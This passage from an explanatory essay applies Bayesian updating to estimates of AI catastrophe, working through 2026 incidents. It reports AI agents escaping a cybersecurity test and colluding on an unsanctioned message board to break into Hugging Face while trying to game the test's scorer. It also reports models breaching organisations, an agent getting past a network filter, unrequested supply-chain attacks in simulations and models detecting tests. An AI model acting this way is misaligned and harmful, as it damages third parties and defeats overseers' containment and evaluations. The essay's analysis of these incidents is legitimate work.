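| 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |

Both people have responded correctly to the evidence, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 45 percentage points to 57. Someone looking only at the percentages might think one of them was ignoring the evidence. The sceptics at 0.12% would need almost eight independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach the 20% at which the worried group began, so it isn't surprising that the two groups still disagreed after a few months of discussion.

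Someone who starts at exactly 0% can never change her mind, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. When Jensen Huang gave a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030, he probably meant a very small number. If he meant it literally, he was saying that no evidence could affect his answer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scorer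 worked than to steal the answers.

The break-in showed that AI agents can get out of a test and cooperate in an attack on a real company. How much it should change anyone's p(doom) depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were not an existential danger. The probabilities below are invented to show three ways of reading it.

| Reading | Chance of such an event if the danger is real | If it is not | 5% becomes | 50% becomes |
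|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 60% | 10% | 24% | 86% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 67% |
| Reassured | 50% | 45% | 5.5% | 53% |

The alarmed reader can point out that hundreds of agents coordinated without permission and that OpenAI identified them a week after the attack ended. Both facts would be surprising if developers usually kept control of their systems. The reassured reader can answer that the agents were trying to do well on a test, as developers had trained them to do. This required no desire for power or survival, and a capable but poorly contained program might do the same even in a world with no risk of AI catastrophe. OpenAI also contained the agents once it knew about them.

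The alarmed reader has the better argument about detection, since slow detection would make a more ambitious attack much worse. If METR is right about motive, so is the reassured reader. But an agent that doesn't want power could still do great damage by accident if it breaks into computers to improve its score. A ratio of about 2 therefore seems more reasonable than 6 or 1.1, though nobody can measure it.

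People in the industry drew different practical conclusions that summer. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei's September call to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to. We can't infer from these positions how far any of them changed his p(doom), because someone who moves from 1% to 2% may still oppose a slowdown, and someone at 25% may have wanted one already.

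There were other incidents besides the break-in. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. If each of the three disclosures independently doubled the odds of catastrophe, someone who started at 5% would reach about 30%. But the incidents may share a cause, such as companies rewarding agents for succeeding and not confining them well enough. If so, someone who learned of that cause from the first incident should change her estimate much less after the others, just as four surprising test scores in the 2022 tournament were little more evidence than one.

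Hindsight also distorts all these ratios. After an accident, a worried person easily believes that she expected it, and a hopeful person that it was always going to happen and means little. They could avoid this by writing down their probabilities before the next result. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 6.3% of simulated runs. An early version of the newer GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, did so in 29.2% with its cyber safeguards switched off.

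Someone who thinks developers are gaining control should expect a lower figure for the next model, and someone who thinks they are losing it should expect a higher one. Each can state a number now and be scored later. They should also agree beforehand on how to check whether the model detects the simulation. Otherwise, the optimist may take credit for a drop that happened only because the model detected it.
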